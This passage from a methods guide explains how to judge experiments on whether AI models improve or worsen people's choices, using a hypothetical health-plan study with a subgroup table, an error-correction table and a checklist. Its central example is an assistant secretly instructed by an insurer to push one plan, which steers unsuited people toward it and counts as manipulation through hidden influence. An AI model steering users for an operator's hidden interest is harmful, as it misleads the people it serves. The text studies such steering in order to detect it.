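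How much this matters depends on what the researcher left open. If she had fixed the rule for suitability and only forgot to announce that she would look at the two groups separately, it matters little. The 20-point gap between the assistants still stands because it is a result on the main outcome. The 22.5-point rise is more than six times its standard error, so no plausible number of other analyses would explain it.

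The evidence for the interaction is weaker. If she compared the effect across 20 characteristics, such as age, sex and department, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 64% even if none of them mattered. Multiplying the interaction's p-value of 0.0049 by 20, a common correction, gives about 0.10. The claim that the assistant has a larger effect on people the plan does not suit would then be a hypothesis for the next study. Doctors have acted too soon on findings like this. According to Schandelmaier and colleagues, an early trial suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and many doctors withheld it from women for years before later trials failed to confirm the difference.

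It is much worse if the researcher chose the rule for suitability after seeing the choices. The insurer's assistant raised the low-premium share by 15 points overall, so almost any group she called "unsuited", even people born in March, would show a rise of about 15 points, and that rise would not be evidence of harm. She could also have sorted people with nearly equal costs into whichever group made the result look better or worse. The study would then show that both assistants changed choices, but not whether the balanced assistant helped or the insurer's did harm.

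### If suitability was measured with error

Some people will forget a prescription or misjudge how much a large bill would hurt them. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of ending up in the wrong group, regardless of what they chose. If the true share of suitable choices is *S*, the recorded share is 0.9*S* + 0.1(1 − *S*) = 0.1 + 0.8*S*. Every recorded difference between conditions is therefore 80% of its true size.

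| Effect compared with plain facts, in points | Recorded | Corrected for 10% random error |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable choices, balanced assistant | +17.0 | +21.3 |
| Suitable choices, insurer's assistant | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| Low-premium share where it suits, insurer's assistant | +10.0 | +9.0 |
| Low-premium share where it does not suit, insurer's assistant | +22.5 | +25.0 |

The correction doesn't settle the overall effect of the insurer's assistant, because the interval widens in the same proportion, to between −9.2 and 1.7.

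Errors that are related to the choice are more dangerous. Perhaps the rule ignored that some people with high medical costs cannot afford a high monthly premium, and the insurer's assistant asked about this. The low-premium plan would then have been right for some of the 90 additional people the researcher counted as misled. Correcting each of these errors turns an apparent loss into a gain, so only 15 such people, one in six, would cancel the 3-point fall. If there were 40, the assistant would have improved choices by 5 points. In the balanced condition, the same kind of error would have to affect 85 people to cancel the assistant's benefit.

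The researcher can check by asking an independent adviser to interview a random sample of employees and decide which plan suits each one, without knowing which plan the employee chose or which condition the employee was in. If the adviser disagrees with the rule equally often across all choices and conditions, the rule's errors are probably random. If the adviser often finds good reasons for the low-premium plan when interviewing people who chose it with the insurer's assistant, the claim of harm is weaker.

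### When people learn about the instructions

After everyone has chosen, the researcher offers the 550 people who picked the low-premium plan with the insurer's assistant a chance to revise. She tells a random half that the assistant had instructions to recommend that plan to everyone. These are the invented numbers who switched to the high-premium plan:

| | Not told about the instructions | Told about the instructions |
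|---|---|---|
| The low-premium plan suits them | 17 of 170 (10%) | 20 of 170 (12%) |
| The low-premium plan does not suit them | 11 of 105 (10%) | 42 of 105 (40%) |

Learning about the instructions raised switching by 29.5 points (95% interval 18.5 to 40.6) among people the plan does not suit, but by only 1.8 points (−4.9 to 8.4) among people it suits. This suggests that the disclosure mostly corrected mistakes, rather than just making people angry with the insurer.

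Real disclosure results are usually less clear. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the choice between the book and the dollar, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each condition with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points for the search engine. It fell just as much among people who had seen the sponsorship labels from the start, which concealment can't easily explain. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing, which described the study as one of AI-driven manipulation, told people more than the labels had. The health-plan researcher should therefore describe the instructions in neutral words. Offering a dollar in place of the book also couldn't show whether anyone in the Salvi study would have preferred another book.

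### Which verdicts the data support

The balanced assistant improved decisions. The whole interval lies above the employer's threshold, and the comparison with plain facts shows that the gain came from the conversation. The study doesn't show that people would choose better next year without the assistant.

The insurer's assistant steered people. The insurer had instructed it in advance which plan to recommend, and it raised that plan's share even among people the plan did not suit. When people used the same model without those instructions, the share of suitable choices was 20 percentage points higher. If the researcher had not seen the instructions, she could still have reported harm to the people the plan did not suit, but she could not have told whether the assistant was deliberately slanted or just bad at working out medical costs. The study doesn't measure the direction effect because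 it has no assistant that favours the high-premium plan.

Before the disclosure test, the study could not settle whether the assistant had manipulated people. With the test, the data support a verdict of manipulation for at least some of the people in the wrong plan, if manipulation means hidden influence. If manipulation requires a false belief or a misplaced emotion, the verdict still depends on what the assistant told them.

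If both mistakes count equally, the results don't establish whether the insurer's assistant made decisions worse overall than a page of plain facts did. This is consistent with the finding of steering, because an assistant can push everyone toward the same option and do little harm on average when that option happens to suit most of them.

### From results to conclusions

| Pattern of results | Permissible conclusion | Conclusion to avoid |
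|---|---|---|
| Choices shift, but nobody measured which option suited whom | The assistant influenced choices | It helped or harmed people |
| Suitable choices rise, with the whole interval above the threshold | It improved decisions compared with that baseline | People learned to decide better alone |
| The interval for suitable choices includes zero and changes that matter | Undecided | It had no effect |
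| The 90% interval lies entirely within the threshold on both sides | Any overall change in quality is too small to matter | No group was harmed |
| Suitable choices fall by more than the threshold | It made decisions worse compared with that baseline | The operator intended this |
| An option fixed by the operator gains among people it does not suit | Harmful steering of those people | Manipulation |
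| The same, and people in the wrong option leave it on learning of the goal, more than a comparison group does | Manipulation, on the hidden-influence account | Everyone who chose the option was manipulated |
| An effect appears only in a subgroup that the researchers found afterwards | A hypothesis for a new study | Any of the verdicts above |

### A checklist for someone else's study

A study with no good answer to the first three questions can't support a verdict on whether an assistant helped or harmed people, however many participants it had. A poor answer to one of the other questions usually only narrows the conclusion.

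1. What did the comparison group have instead of the assistant, and does the headline claim use that comparison?
2. Did the researchers assign people to the conditions at random, and did they analyse everyone they assigned?
3. By what standard is one choice better than another, and did the researchers fix it before seeing the results and measure it before the assistant could affect it?
4. How large a difference would matter, who decided that, and was the study large enough to detect it?
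5. Is there an interval for each difference, and does any claim of "no effect" rest on an equivalence test?
6. Did the researchers look separately at people the favoured option suits and people it does not?
7. For each subgroup claim, did they predict the direction, test the interaction and say how many subgroups they tried?
8. How many people would have to be in the wrong group to reverse the verdict?
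9. Does a claim of steering rest on the operator's instructions or on randomly assigned recommendations, or only on a shift in choices?
10. Does a claim of manipulation rest on evidence about people's reasoning, such as false beliefs or a change of mind when they learned the assistant's goal?
11. Does the published analysis match the registration, protocol and analysis plan, and has anyone independent checked?
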